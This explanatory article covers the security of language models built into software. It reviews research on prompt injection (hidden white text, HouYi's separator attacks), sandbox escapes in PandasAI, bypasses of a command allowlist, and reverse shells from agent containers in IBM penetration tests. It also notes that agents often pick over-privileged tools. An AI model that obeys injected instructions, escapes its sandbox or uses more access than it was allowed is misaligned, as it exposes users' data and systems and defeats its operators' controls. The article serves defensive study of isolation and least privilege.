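# Language models added to existing software without sandboxing or network segmentation

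## Language models inside existing software, and the safeguards in question

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one short piece (a token) at a time. Since late 2022, companies have built these models into existing software such as email clients, office suites, help desks, databases and programming tools. Unlike a standalone chatbot, an integrated model receives the software's own data, and its output can trigger the software's functions. Security engineers have long had methods for adding untrusted components to important systems, mostly by limiting what the components can access. Companies did not always apply those methods to language models, and how much that matters depends on how an integration works.

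### One email through a help desk

For example, a company that sells goods online might answer customers' emails using help-desk software, which collects incoming messages, shows staff the customer's record from a database, and sends their replies. The company then adds an assistant, a language model that reads each email, looks up the customer's record and drafts a reply to questions such as where a parcel is.

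The help-desk application receives her message as it always did. It then assembles a prompt, the text the model will receive, from the developer's instructions (be polite, discuss only orders), a description of each tool (a function the model can call), and the body of the email. The application sends the prompt to the model, which in many products runs on another company's servers, and the model returns text. The developer has set a fixed format for tool calls, so when the application finds the lookup function's name followed by the customer's address in that text, it runs the lookup. The application, not the model, connects to the database, using the help desk's own account, which can read every customer's record because the staff need to.

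The application appends the record to the prompt and sends the result to the model again. This time the model outputs a draft saying that the parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday. An employee checks the draft and sends it, or the application sends it directly if the company has chosen to skip the check.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe the same cycle as an algorithm for AI agents, programs that run a model and its tools in a loop. The program keeps everything in a single list of messages. It passes the list to the model, runs any tool call in the output, appends the result to the list, and repeats until the task ends or the loop reaches its limit.

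Outside text enters the help desk's prompt when the application pastes in the email. It can also enter with the database record, which may hold text that customers typed, such as a delivery note or an old complaint. The model's output becomes an action when the application runs a tool call and when a reply goes out.

### Prompt injection, and why a label does not stop it

Suppose the next email asks about a parcel but also contains an instruction in white text on a white background. The instruction is to look up a different customer and copy that customer's record into the reply. If the model's output follows it, the application will run the lookup as it did before. This is prompt injection, the use of text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user.

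In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model himself. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* (2023) gives the example of a shoe shop's chatbot whose prompt is a paragraph of instructions followed by the customer's message. If a customer tells the bot to ignore those instructions and call the user a silly goose, it will very likely do so. This does little harm, because the bot insults only the customer who typed the request.

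In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email, web page or document, and needs no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a line in his CV approving himself for interview. The white text in the help-desk email works the same way. Criminals have begun to try this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

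Developers try to prevent such attacks by telling the model that the email is only data, but that warning is itself just more text in the prompt. Older software had a similar problem. Websites used to build commands in SQL, the language of database queries, by inserting a visitor's input into the command, so a visitor who typed a command into the username box could delete the whole table of users. Parameterised queries solved this by giving the database engine the command and the username separately, so that the engine never treats the username as a command. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, drew this parallel and hoped for an equivalent for language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. Four days later Willison published a less hopeful post, *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, and by April 2023 had added a note that separate inputs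 looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

David C attributes the difficulty to the fact that a database engine processes commands and values separately, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers can put markers around the email, and model makers train their models to give less authority to text labeled "tool" than to text labeled "user". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

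*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence of what happens to role labels inside a model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the differences the labels caused. They then labelled an entire conversation as user text and ran the classifier on it. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still scored 85 percent as reasoning and 2 percent as user text, so style had outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifier showed the least confusion about roles to 70 percent where it showed the most. In a separate test, the researchers reworded hostile text to keep its argument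 but remove its characteristic style. The success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent, which is fairly good evidence that style is a cause of the attacks' success.

Models have nonetheless become much harder to inject. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Most hostile emails to a help desk running such a model should fail, but the success rate covers only the attacks tested, and anyone can email a help desk as often as they like. A parameterised query, by contrast, rules out injection through its parameters, so there is no success rate to measure. It therefore still matters what an attacker gains from a successful injection,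 which depends on the integration's reach, meaning everything it can read, change or contact with the access it has.

### Four ordinary safeguards

Developers limited what programs could access long before language models existed. Suppose the help desk has for years used a small program to convert PDF attachments into preview images, and an attacker emails a PDF that exploits a bug to take control of the converter.

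A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and system functions a program can access. Linux, for instance, can give a program its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network. In a sandbox, the hijacked converter can open only the PDF and its output folder, so the attacker cannot read the file with the database password.

Network segmentation divides a network so that each machine can contact only the machines it needs to. The converter's machine needs to exchange files with the help-desk server but not with the payroll server, so the network blocks its connections to payroll. This limits lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one compromised machine or account to others on the same network.

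Egress filtering blocks outgoing connections except those to a list of approved addresses, called an allowlist. An attacker who obtained customer data through the converter could not upload it to their own server. Moving data out in this way is called exfiltration.

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task requires. The help desk's search page needs to read customer records but not delete them. If its database account has no right to delete, an attacker can't destroy the table by SQL injection through the username box, even if the programmer forgot to use a parameterised query.

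Sandboxing, network segmentation and egress filtering together make up isolation. Least privilege complements them, because isolation does little to prevent misuse of the access a program needs for its job. All four are designed on the assumption that a break-in has already happened, and none of them prevents one.

### Isolating the model, and isolating what it drives

Sandboxing needs to confine the tools and any code that the application runs on the model's behalf. A barrier around the model alone, which the phrase "sandboxing the AI" suggests, would achieve almost nothing in the help desk. The model takes in text and returns text, and the application outside the barrier would still run database lookups on its output.

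Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system. The model is an untrusted user, the tools are the system functions open to that user, and the program that runs the loop is the kernel, which has to enforce the rules whatever the user does. Two of the four open-source agents they examined offer examples of confinement. IronClaw runs tools in a sandbox that exposes only a workspace folder and an allowlist of web addresses, though tools that reach it through a separate tool server run outside the sandbox. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox and was the only one of the four to filter network traffic across all its channels. All four agents still fed trusted and untrusted text into the same prompt, and confining the tools does not prevent the resulting prompt injection.

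How much a sandbox helps depends on the tool. LangChain, an open-source library for connecting models to other software, once shipped a component named llm_math that used a model to turn a maths question into Python code and then ran the code. The design relied on maths prompts producing only maths. NVIDIA's security testers showed that a user could get the model to repeat code the user had chosen, which the component then ran. This is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs of their choice on someone else's machine. In a sandbox with no files worth reading and no network access, the attacker could have done little more than run calculations. In later advice drawn from several years of assessments, NVIDIA lists the direct execution of model-written code among the most serious and recurring problems.

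The help desk's lookup, by contrast, is an ordinary database query doing what its developer built it to do, so any sandbox would have to allow it. The stolen record then leaves in a reply to the person who wrote in, and egress filtering must allow such replies for the help desk to answer anyone. The safeguard that applies here is least privilege. NVIDIA recommends that every call to a service carry the lowest privilege of anyone whose text has entered the prompt, and David C endorses much the same rule. An assistant handling a stranger's email could then look up only what that stranger may see. Without such a rule, the application is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

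### How models came to be connected

According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the security company privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, before the flaw had a name. Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, were open to "a prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credits that tweet with coining the term. Willison had independently proposed the same name on 12 September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was given a sentence to translate and instead followed an instruction in it. That same week a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work. Users soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president, though it could take no action other than tweeting.

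LangChain, released in October 2022, made it easy to connect a language model to many more systems. Its ready-made "chains" passed a user's words to a model and the model's output to a Python interpreter, a web service or a database. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes the database case, in which the library has a model translate a user's question into an SQL query. The llm_math flaw was first reported publicly on 30 January 2023. LangChain fixed that exploit, which had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and later removed the component from its core library, along with two others that let an attacker redirect web requests or run database commands. NVIDIA considered these chains largely examples of what the library could do and found no fault in the core. Even so, a developer in early 2023 could import one and connect it to a live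 database.

Within a few months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Microsoft introduced Bing Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and email. Google introduced Bard, and OpenAI introduced plugins that connected ChatGPT to outside services. Many observers saw this as a commercial race. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection and warned that text an application merely retrieves could steer it. They first circulated the paper in February 2023 and later revised it to cover the newer launches.

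The researchers tested some of their attacks on a mock assistant that could read and send email, search, open web addresses and consult an address book. In one demonstration, instructions in an incoming email made the assistant read the address book and forward the message to the contacts in it, where other assistants might read it. The researchers also steered the real Bing Chat through comments hidden in a web page open in the browser beside it. Their attack texts often worked on the first attempt. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were much more fragile and lost most of their effect inside larger programs. The mock assistant did not affect any real systems, and the researchers did not measure success rates, so the work shows that such attacks were possible in early 2023 but not how reliable they were.

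Greshake and colleagues also argued that the "AI-integration race" was outpacing adequate guardrails and safety evaluations. Their experiments could not settle this, because they saw Bing Chat only from outside and had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or the ChatGPT plugins. Checking the claim would require looking inside many integrations and counting how often isolation was missing. If it often was, researchers would then need to find out why. Developers may not have known the risk, may have known it but found isolation too slow or too expensive, or may have judged that isolation would not help. Whether that last judgement is right depends on how much difference isolation makes once a single injection has succeeded.

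## Code reviews of many applications: how often isolation was missing

Several research teams have each examined many integrations, mostly by searching public source code for places where a model's output reaches a dangerous function. Most counted flaws, successful injections or the functions that a tool can call, rather than missing isolation. Only some of those counts show whether anything isolated the model's output from the rest of the machine.

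### Tracing a prompt to running code

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied remote code execution (RCE) flaws, starting with frameworks, the libraries developers use to build integrations. They sampled 11 Python frameworks, from Auto-GPT, with 159,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, to pandas-llm, with 18. They first circulated the paper in September 2023. The final version, published in October 2024, includes some flaws registered that year.

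Their tool, LLMSmith, starts from a function that executes code, such as Python's exec, and searches the framework for files that mention it. It maps the function calls in those files and traces them backwards from exec, caller by caller, until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. In LangChain, one chain leads from exec up to create_csv_agent, which lets an application's users ask questions about a spreadsheet. LLMSmith does not check whether a user's text actually passes through the whole chain, so the researchers examined each chain by hand and tried to exploit it.

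The team extracted 51 chains and could turn 44 of them into arbitrary code execution. Several chains can lead to the same flaw, so the final count was 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17. The team was credited with 13 entries in CVE, the public register of known vulnerabilities, six of them with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) gives the number of entries as 11, but the original paper lists 13 credited to the team and one more that other people had found first.

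In 11 of the 20 cases on the same list, the framework executed model-written code without any check. Five more flaws were in PandasAI and pandas-llm, whose developers had written their own sandboxes. PandasAI's sandbox restricted the keywords and functions generated code could use. The researchers escaped it with ordinary features of Python, for instance by starting from a harmless built-in object and following its chain of parent classes to a function that runs shell commands. LlamaIndex, another framework, fixed its flaw, but the researchers got around the fix through a third-party library.

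Auto-GPT was the only one of the 11 frameworks with no listed vulnerability. It ran generated Python in a Docker container, a packaged environment with its own view of files and processes. LLMSmith found two chains to code execution there, but the researchers did not count them because the code could not access the host machine's data. Other researchers had already found a way to escape the container by overwriting its configuration file.

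### What happened in live apps

Liu and colleagues also attacked apps on the public web, because a flaw in a framework does harm only through the applications built on it. They searched GitHub for code that called six of the vulnerable functions and filtered the resulting 453 repositories down to 24 working apps. They found another 27 by searching app directories and social networks for descriptions such as "data analysis". They had reason to suspect that all 51 ran model-written code, so the results do not describe integrations in general.

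To check whether an app really ran code, the researchers first asked it to compute the hash of a random string, which a model cannot guess. They then tried a shell command that lists files, a request to their own server, and finally a script that gives an attacker remote control of the machine. Twenty apps passed the first test, sixteen ran the shell commands, and sixteen could contact the researchers' server. The researchers gained control of the machine through fourteen apps, and through four of those they gained access to root, the account with unlimited rights. Two of the four were already running as root. A seventeenth app allowed SQL injection.

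These results are the closest this literature has to a direct count of missing isolation. Of 20 apps that ran code, 16 had no sandbox that could stop a stranger's shell command, and none of those 16 used egress filtering to block connections to unfamiliar addresses. The researchers identified only two apps with protection against malicious code, and both ran the code in the visitor's browser instead of on the server.

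The overall success rate of 17 in 51 is harder to interpret because safeguards do not explain why most of the other 34 apps survived. Thirteen were malfunctioning, and ten could not run code at all.

### A high injection rate that leaves isolation unmeasured

*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), by a different team whose lead authors share the same surnames, tested whether injection worked on commercial products. In a pilot with ten apps, injection phrases from earlier work partly worked on only two. Some apps treated the user's text as material to analyse rather than as a question, and others required a fixed format.

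The researchers then built HouYi, which assembles an attack from three parts: an input that looks normal for the app, then a separator that leads the model to treat everything before it as finished (for instance, by switching to German), and finally the attacker's request. HouYi uses the app's responses to rewrite the parts until the attack works.

The sample was 36 apps listed on SuperTools, a directory of AI products, and open to new users without a waiting list. An app counted as vulnerable if it carried out at least one of five requests: to reveal its hidden prompt, write a sorting program, append a word to its answer, write a spam email, or persuade users to give their ages. Thirty-one of the 36 apps were vulnerable. Ten vendors confirmed the finding, including Notion, whose software had more than 20 million users.

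HouYi's 86 percent measures how easily an attacker could redirect the models in these apps in 2023, not whether the apps were isolated. None of the five requests involves opening a file, querying a database or contacting another machine, so even perfect isolation would not have helped an app pass the test. The five apps that resisted did so for other reasons. Three used specialised models, one passed the model's output through many processing steps, and one combined the model with a speech system.

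### Popular agents, and why the rates differ so much

By 2025 researchers had moved on to agents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, studied 20 widely used open-source agents that offer a web service. Their tool, AgentFuzz, is a fuzzer, a program that feeds varied inputs to other software until something breaks. AgentFuzz finds code paths in the agent that lead to dangerous functions and has a language model write a request meant to trigger the feature that uses such a path. It runs the agent on that request, measures how close the execution came to the dangerous function, and rewrites the request.

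One agent had a document-search tool that passed any text after the label "source_doc:" to eval, a Python function that executes code. An attacker could run a command by asking the agent to search for a document with that command in its name. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the 20 agents. The researchers confirmed that all 34 were exploitable, and 23 have CVE entries. Seven of the 14 agents had more than 10,000 stars on GitHub.

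Fourteen in 20 agents had an unsafe path, but some of them may have run in a container, and Liu and colleagues counted a flaw either way. The count therefore cannot be read as a rate of missing sandboxes. They argue that an attacker inside a container could still steal the key the agent uses to pay for its model, or delete users' records from a database the agent can access. That is a good argument against relying on a container alone.

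Resource limits also seem to have been a weak point. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* used a similar fuzzer on 20 open-source agents and found 36 ways to make them exhaust their resources, affecting 16 of the agents.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched much more widely and found a much lower rate. It scanned 4,772 GitHub repositories without running any of them. The tool marks a model's output as tainted, follows it through the program, and flags any path by which it reaches one of 236 sensitive functions. It then uses a language model to discard paths that the developer has guarded or that no outsider can influence. This left 101 paths in 75 projects, or 1.6 percent of the sample. Seventy-four led to functions that run code or commands, 15 to file operations, nine to web requests that the server could be tricked into making, two to email and one to a database. Developers had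 confirmed seven as vulnerabilities and fixed five.

The 70 percent rate in one study and the 1.6 percent rate in another are compatible because the studies covered different software. The first looked at popular agents with a web service, which run tools for their users, while the second scanned GitHub broadly and probably included many projects that only display a model's answer. The broader scan also missed flaws, finding only 27 of 35 known cases in its developers' own test. However, 94 of its 101 reports remained unconfirmed, and an unanswered report may be a real flaw or a false alarm.

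Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian give a reason to expect such variation. In their analysis, the vulnerability usually lies in a component that already trusted its input too much, such as a database or a template engine, and the model gives an attacker a way to influence that input. The rate of serious flaws should then depend mostly on which components a developer has connected to the model. The figure for code-running agents is therefore a poor guide for a help desk assistant that can only look up parcels.

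Lists of known flaws are even less useful for estimating how often isolation was missing. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected 3,859 apps from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and applications. They searched user discussions for words related to risk and found 50 issues with the apps themselves. They also found 1,229 recorded vulnerabilities in the libraries that the apps depend on. The number for apps is low mainly because few users report problems, and it includes issues such as bias and false information. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) assembled 116 vulnerabilities as test cases for automated repair but did not count the applications without such flaws.

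### What tool servers can access

Many newer integrations get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers tools such as "send a message" or "search these files", and any compatible assistant can call them. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) downloaded the code of 2,562 servers listed on the MCP Market website and searched it for functions that use sensitive resources.

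Of the 2,562 servers, 1,438 (56 percent) used network functions, 1,237 used system functions, such as those that start other programs, and 613 read or wrote files. Most of these abilities are probably legitimate, since a web-search server, for example, needs the network. The researchers considered one server for publishing blog posts a clear risk because it could both start programs and copy files without restriction. They did not test how many of the servers an attacker could exploit.

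According to Li and colleagues, an MCP server typically runs directly on the user's machine with little or no isolation, whereas a phone confines each app and checks its permissions. If that is right, about half of the servers could start programs with the user's own access. The researchers describe the lack of isolation as a feature of the architecture and did not measure how many users run their servers in a container. They also report that servers with ten stars or fewer accounted for most of the sensitive calls, and suggest that obscure servers are riskier. The total does not support this, because it does not account for how many obscure servers there are.

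Access can be too broad even when a server's code is sound. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. An older type of access token that covers repositories gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A newer type of token can restrict the assistant to that repository, but the user's later tasks may involve fixing code there or working in a different repository.

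Ordinary software also often has more access than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub in which 99.8 percent had excess access, and a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts that used only 1 percent of their permissions. With language models, however, outsiders can now write text that steers the component holding the excess access. Some agents also use excess access without any attacker. In a test of 544 scenarios cited in the same paper, six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30 percent of the time.

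### Permissions in five commercial agents

Companies rarely publish their agents' code, so outsiders have to study the agents by using them. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026) studied five products this way: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's ChatGPT in chat mode, ChatGPT in agent mode, and its desktop agent, Codex. They created fresh accounts, granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder, and asked for tasks that needed those permissions. They repeated the tasks under each available setting, then withdrew the permissions and checked whether access had ended.

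Four of the five asked the user to approve actions at least sometimes. ChatGPT's chat mode was the strictest and required approval for every action that a permission covered. Agent mode, in which the model operates a browser on a remote machine, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. A remote browser keeps the agent off the user's computer but doesn't protect an email account the browser can open.

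Claude's settings did not always work as their labels suggested. With "Needs approval" selected, the chatbot created an email draft without asking, and its log recorded that no approval was required. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft is a mild case because nobody receives it, but users could stop these automatic approvals only by blocking the tool entirely. In Claude Cowork, a session with access to a folder still had that access whenever the user reopened it. Codex also had an automatic reviewer, a model that approves actions in the user's place, but it was off by default and users could see the setting.

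Approval prompts are a weaker safeguard than a technical limit because they depend on someone reading them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of prompts. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but a person who nearly always clicks yes could easily miss the rare hostile request. Michael and Roesner could not see inside the products, so their walkthroughs show which permissions the user can set and whether the agent respects them, but not what sandboxes or network filters the companies run.

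### Isolation that the code does not show

A company can run flawed code in a container, behind a network filter, or with a database account that can read only one table. These protections need not appear in the application's repository, so a review of source code tends to overstate how often isolation is missing. It can also understate this when a repository contains a sandbox that the company has switched off.

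The live tests in the LLMSmith study partly avoid this problem because they ran against whatever protection the host had. They also suggest that open-source samples look worse than closed ones. Among the 24 apps with public code, 13 let the researchers run commands and none had protection against malicious code. Among the 27 apps from directories and social networks, which more closely resemble commercial software, three let them run commands and two had protection. Five apps are far too few for a reliable rate, and attackers who cannot read the code will miss some flaws.

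In the live tests, the researchers recorded whether they had obtained root on the first machine but did not try to move on to other systems, so their results don't show whether the networks were segmented. The other studies did not measure segmentation either. This may be the most important gap for a company that connects a model to its internal systems, because an attacker there could reach more machines than from an app on a hobbyist's rented server.

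Researchers found the flaws in these studies, usually in their own installations, and reported them to the developers, so the flaws are not breaches. To do damage, a criminal would need to find a running copy of the application, get text into it, and find something there worth stealing.

### Whether defaults have improved since 2023

Some defaults have changed. In the 2023 sample, only one of 11 frameworks, Auto-GPT, used a container that kept generated code away from the host. Two of the four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined in 2026 confined their tools, and LangChain has moved its riskiest components out of its core library. After the LLMSmith disclosures, LangChain, LlamaIndex and the hosting platform Streamlit warned developers about functions that execute code, and other companies began to offer cloud sandboxes built for model-written code.

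It is much less certain whether the typical default has improved. Four agents are a small sample, and Pirch and colleagues did not choose them to match the earlier frameworks. The 14 flawed agents of 2025 were popular products, released well after the first warnings. None of these studies repeated the 2023 live tests on newer apps, which would be the obvious way to find out, or counted how many agents are open to the internet without a sandbox. The evidence fits a modest improvement, concentrated in products whose developers prioritized security. In other products, isolation still seems to depend on the person who installs the software, as with an MCP server that runs with its user's full access until someone puts it in a container.

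## Penetration tests of two company products

Penetration testers have the owner's permission and can follow a break-in to whatever it reaches, so their tests can show more than a code review or an outsider's attack on a live product. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research describe two penetration tests from 2025 on proprietary products in which a language model could run code. Companies tend to review proprietary code more strictly than volunteers review open-source code, and the researchers wanted to know whether this had made the agents safer.

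Eykholt and colleagues had access that outsiders almost never get. They read the first product's source code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and after the tests they asked both development teams what protections had been in place. They don't name either product or explain why they chose these two from their regular work, which covers both internal and external systems. Testers are also more likely to write up a test that found something. Both products were compromised, but a sample of two selected this way can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the industry. The tests are still a detailed example of how isolation can be missing inside a company with formal security reviews.

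### An assistant that resolves GitHub issues

The first product is an assistant that proposes fixes for GitHub issues, which are posts on a code repository that report a bug or request a feature. When a developer adds a special tag to an issue, the assistant copies the repository to its own server and gives the issue and all its comments to one or more agents, which look for the faulty code and suggest a remedy. The assistant picks the best suggestion by majority vote or by using another model. If the developer has enabled editing and adds an editing tag, more agents write the new code, and the assistant posts the result as a comment or as a pull request, a proposed change that a developer can accept or reject.

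Anyone who can open an issue could attack this assistant, and on a public repository that usually includes anyone with a GitHub account. Outsiders cannot apply the tag themselves, so they need someone with write access to tag the issue without realizing it is malicious. The researchers also considered a hostile repository owner, who could tag the issue themselves and plant malicious files in the code. An owner would benefit mainly because the assistant's server also handled other people's repositories.

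A developer who read the issue first might still miss the injected instructions. GitHub formats issues with Markdown, which displays a link with no visible text as blank space, but the assistant reads the raw text, including any instructions inside the link. The assistant was also open to the public and posted detailed comments even when an injection failed, so an attacker could refine the wording in a personal repository before trying it on a more valuable one.

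The agents had functions for browsing files and a terminal tool for running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The developers restricted the terminal to an allowlist of commands, banned certain options of those commands, and blocked the symbols that redirect a command's output. They had built the allowlist from commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, leaving out any they considered dangerous, such as the one for deleting files.

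The allowlist failed because it approved commands by name, which is a poor guide to what a command can do. Two of the approved commands, one for finding files and one for editing text, have little-known features that can start any other program. The developers had banned one such option in the file-finding command but missed another that does nearly the same thing. The filter also relied on exact text patterns and skipped the list of banned commands once it found an approved one, so an attacker could append a banned command to an approved one. PandasAI's home-made sandbox had a similar weakness.

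An outsider could therefore remotely execute code on the assistant's server by filing an issue. The commands ran in a container, but the container could make outgoing connections. The testers had it connect to their own server and typed further commands through that connection. This technique, called a reverse shell, is useful to attackers because many networks block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones. From inside the container, the testers could also reach internal resources, including cloud storage that held copies of the repositories subscribed to the assistant, so an issue filed against one project could have exposed the code of others.

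The testers worked on an isolated pre-production copy to avoid disrupting the live service, so they did not demonstrate the theft of real customers' code. The live application ran in the company's internal production clusters, where network rules might have been stricter or an attacker might have found more to steal. Even so, the test reveals more about a company's internal network than the code reviews do, because the testers went beyond the first machine and found storage that the assistant did not need for the issue at hand. Egress filtering would have stopped the reverse shell. Limiting the assistant's account to the repository under repair would have protected the other repositories from a hijacked assistant, even without a filter.

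The product's models, by contrast, ran in isolation on separate cloud machines. That did little to contain these attacks, because the application that ran the shell commands was inside the internal clusters.

Another attack on the same assistant would have worked even in a perfect sandbox. The assistant compared the error messages in an issue with the code instead of reproducing the reported bug, and when they disagreed it often treated the issue as correct. An attacker could invent an error and add instructions to change the assistant's copy of the code to match it. The original repository was unchanged, but the assistant based its proposed fix on the altered copy, and the fix could introduce a security hole. Isolation has to allow each of these steps because the assistant's job is to read issues, edit a working copy and propose patches. A developer still had to accept the patch, and Eykholt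 and colleagues do not report how often an injection produced a convincing one.

A different IBM team showed that such a product can work largely without a terminal. *Resolving Java Code Repository Issues with iSWE Agent* (Ganhotra, Serhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose first agent has seven read-only tools for looking up files, classes and the connections between functions. Its second agent edits a copy of the code held in memory. Only the step that builds the project to check for errors runs in a container. The team chose this design partly because sandboxing arbitrary commands takes time, memory and disk space and makes the system more complicated. iSWE still ranked at or near the top of two public benchmarks for Java. The design applies least privilege to the choice of tools and would have removed the easiest route from an issue to the server, though a false bug report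 could still mislead the agent that writes the patch.

### A platform for building agents

The second product was a feature of an AI service. Customers used it to build chatbot agents, gave them tools from a library, and published them at randomly generated public web addresses. Two of the tools ran Python on the provider's servers. One ran code that the model wrote, and the other let customers write their own tools. The researchers assumed the attacker was a customer. Because the product let customers run Python by design, the researchers tested what a customer's code could reach beyond that customer's own agents.

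The platform put almost no restrictions on the code. Its developers saw it as a playground and assumed that customers would add safeguards before using an agent in production. When the testers asked for a program that would open a reverse shell, the model generated it with a warning that it was potentially unsafe, and the platform ran it. The tool builder's debugging page would also run a customer's function with any input without using the model, so this route would have stayed open even if the model had refused every dangerous request.

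The second test was an unusually direct check of isolation because the testers did not have to get past a filter or a model first. The code ran in a container managed by Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. The container had unrestricted outgoing connections, few limits on the operating system functions that code could call, and access to sensitive resources on its host machine.

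The testers also found material that the provider should have removed from the container, including root certificates, the addresses of internal services, and other internal system data. Root certificates help programs check a server's identity and are not passwords, so the addresses were probably more useful to an attacker deciding which machines to try next. Separately, files persisted from one container to the next, even when the testers returned later, so one customer might have been able to read files left by another customer's agent.

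Eykholt and colleagues describe lateral movement from this container as possible but do not report carrying it out. They established that egress filtering was missing, but not whether the internal services would have accepted a connection. They also did not consider strangers who found a published agent's public address. If that agent had the Python interpreter, a stranger might have been able to use prompt injection to run code in the weak container, which would have exposed it to more people than the platform's own customers.

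Both products used containers, so a container alone does not show that a system is isolated. IBM's *Authoring Python-Based Tools*, a guide to the company's agent builder, watsonx Orchestrate, describes each Python tool as running in an isolated container with its own virtual environment, which keeps the code separate from the host. That is the right place to start, but the protection also depends on which addresses the container can reach, which credentials it holds, and whether the provider erases its storage after use.

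### What the developers had relied on

The issue assistant's team told the researchers that users who tag an issue are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But users can't knowingly consent to instructions in the hidden Markdown. A repository's owner who tags an issue may also accept risks to that repository, but has no authority to accept them for the owners of other repositories in the same cloud storage.

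The assistant's second defence was the command filter. The developers had written several layers of rules for it, so they clearly knew that a terminal was dangerous. The isolation was probably weak because they thought the filter and the user's approval had already dealt with the risk.

The third was the cloud infrastructure, which had already hosted other applications and which the developers assumed was secure enough for an agent. An ordinary application offers a fixed set of functions, and outsiders can't make it run their own programs unless it has a bug, so running it in a container with open outgoing connections is a fairly modest risk. An agent with a terminal writes new commands based on text that may come from outsiders, which makes the same container much more dangerous.

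The infrastructure also had logging and monitoring for unusual behaviour, but these did not flag the malicious activity. The agents' actions came from a trusted internal service, not from an external address. If a hijacked assistant opens a stored repository, for example, the request comes from the same service that opens repositories for legitimate work. Eykholt and colleagues compare such an agent to an insider controlled by an outsider. Detecting the attack would require checking whether the action fit the task, using a record of what the agent had been reading and doing.

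The systems did not always log the model's reasoning, tool calls and their results. Ordinary logs would show which commands had run, but investigators might struggle to trace a command back to a comment on an issue. Operators also rarely blocked an agent's actions as they happened, because this could make the agent perform worse.

These conversations are among the few first-hand accounts of the decisions behind a weakly isolated product. But the researchers asked what security measures the teams had taken, not why nobody had restricted the containers further. The developers were also answering after testers had broken into their products, when they had some reason to present earlier choices as deliberate. Their answers are good evidence of what they relied on but weaker evidence of why they left isolation out. Researchers have put that second question to larger numbers of developers in surveys.

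### OpenClaw and the sandbox that users must switch on

To see whether agents had become safer since the 2025 tests, Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram. It can run shell commands, control a browser and work with files. The researchers chose it because companies often copy or adapt popular open-source agents. Because OpenClaw is a different kind of product and has a different developer, the comparison can't show whether the two products tested in 2025 improved.

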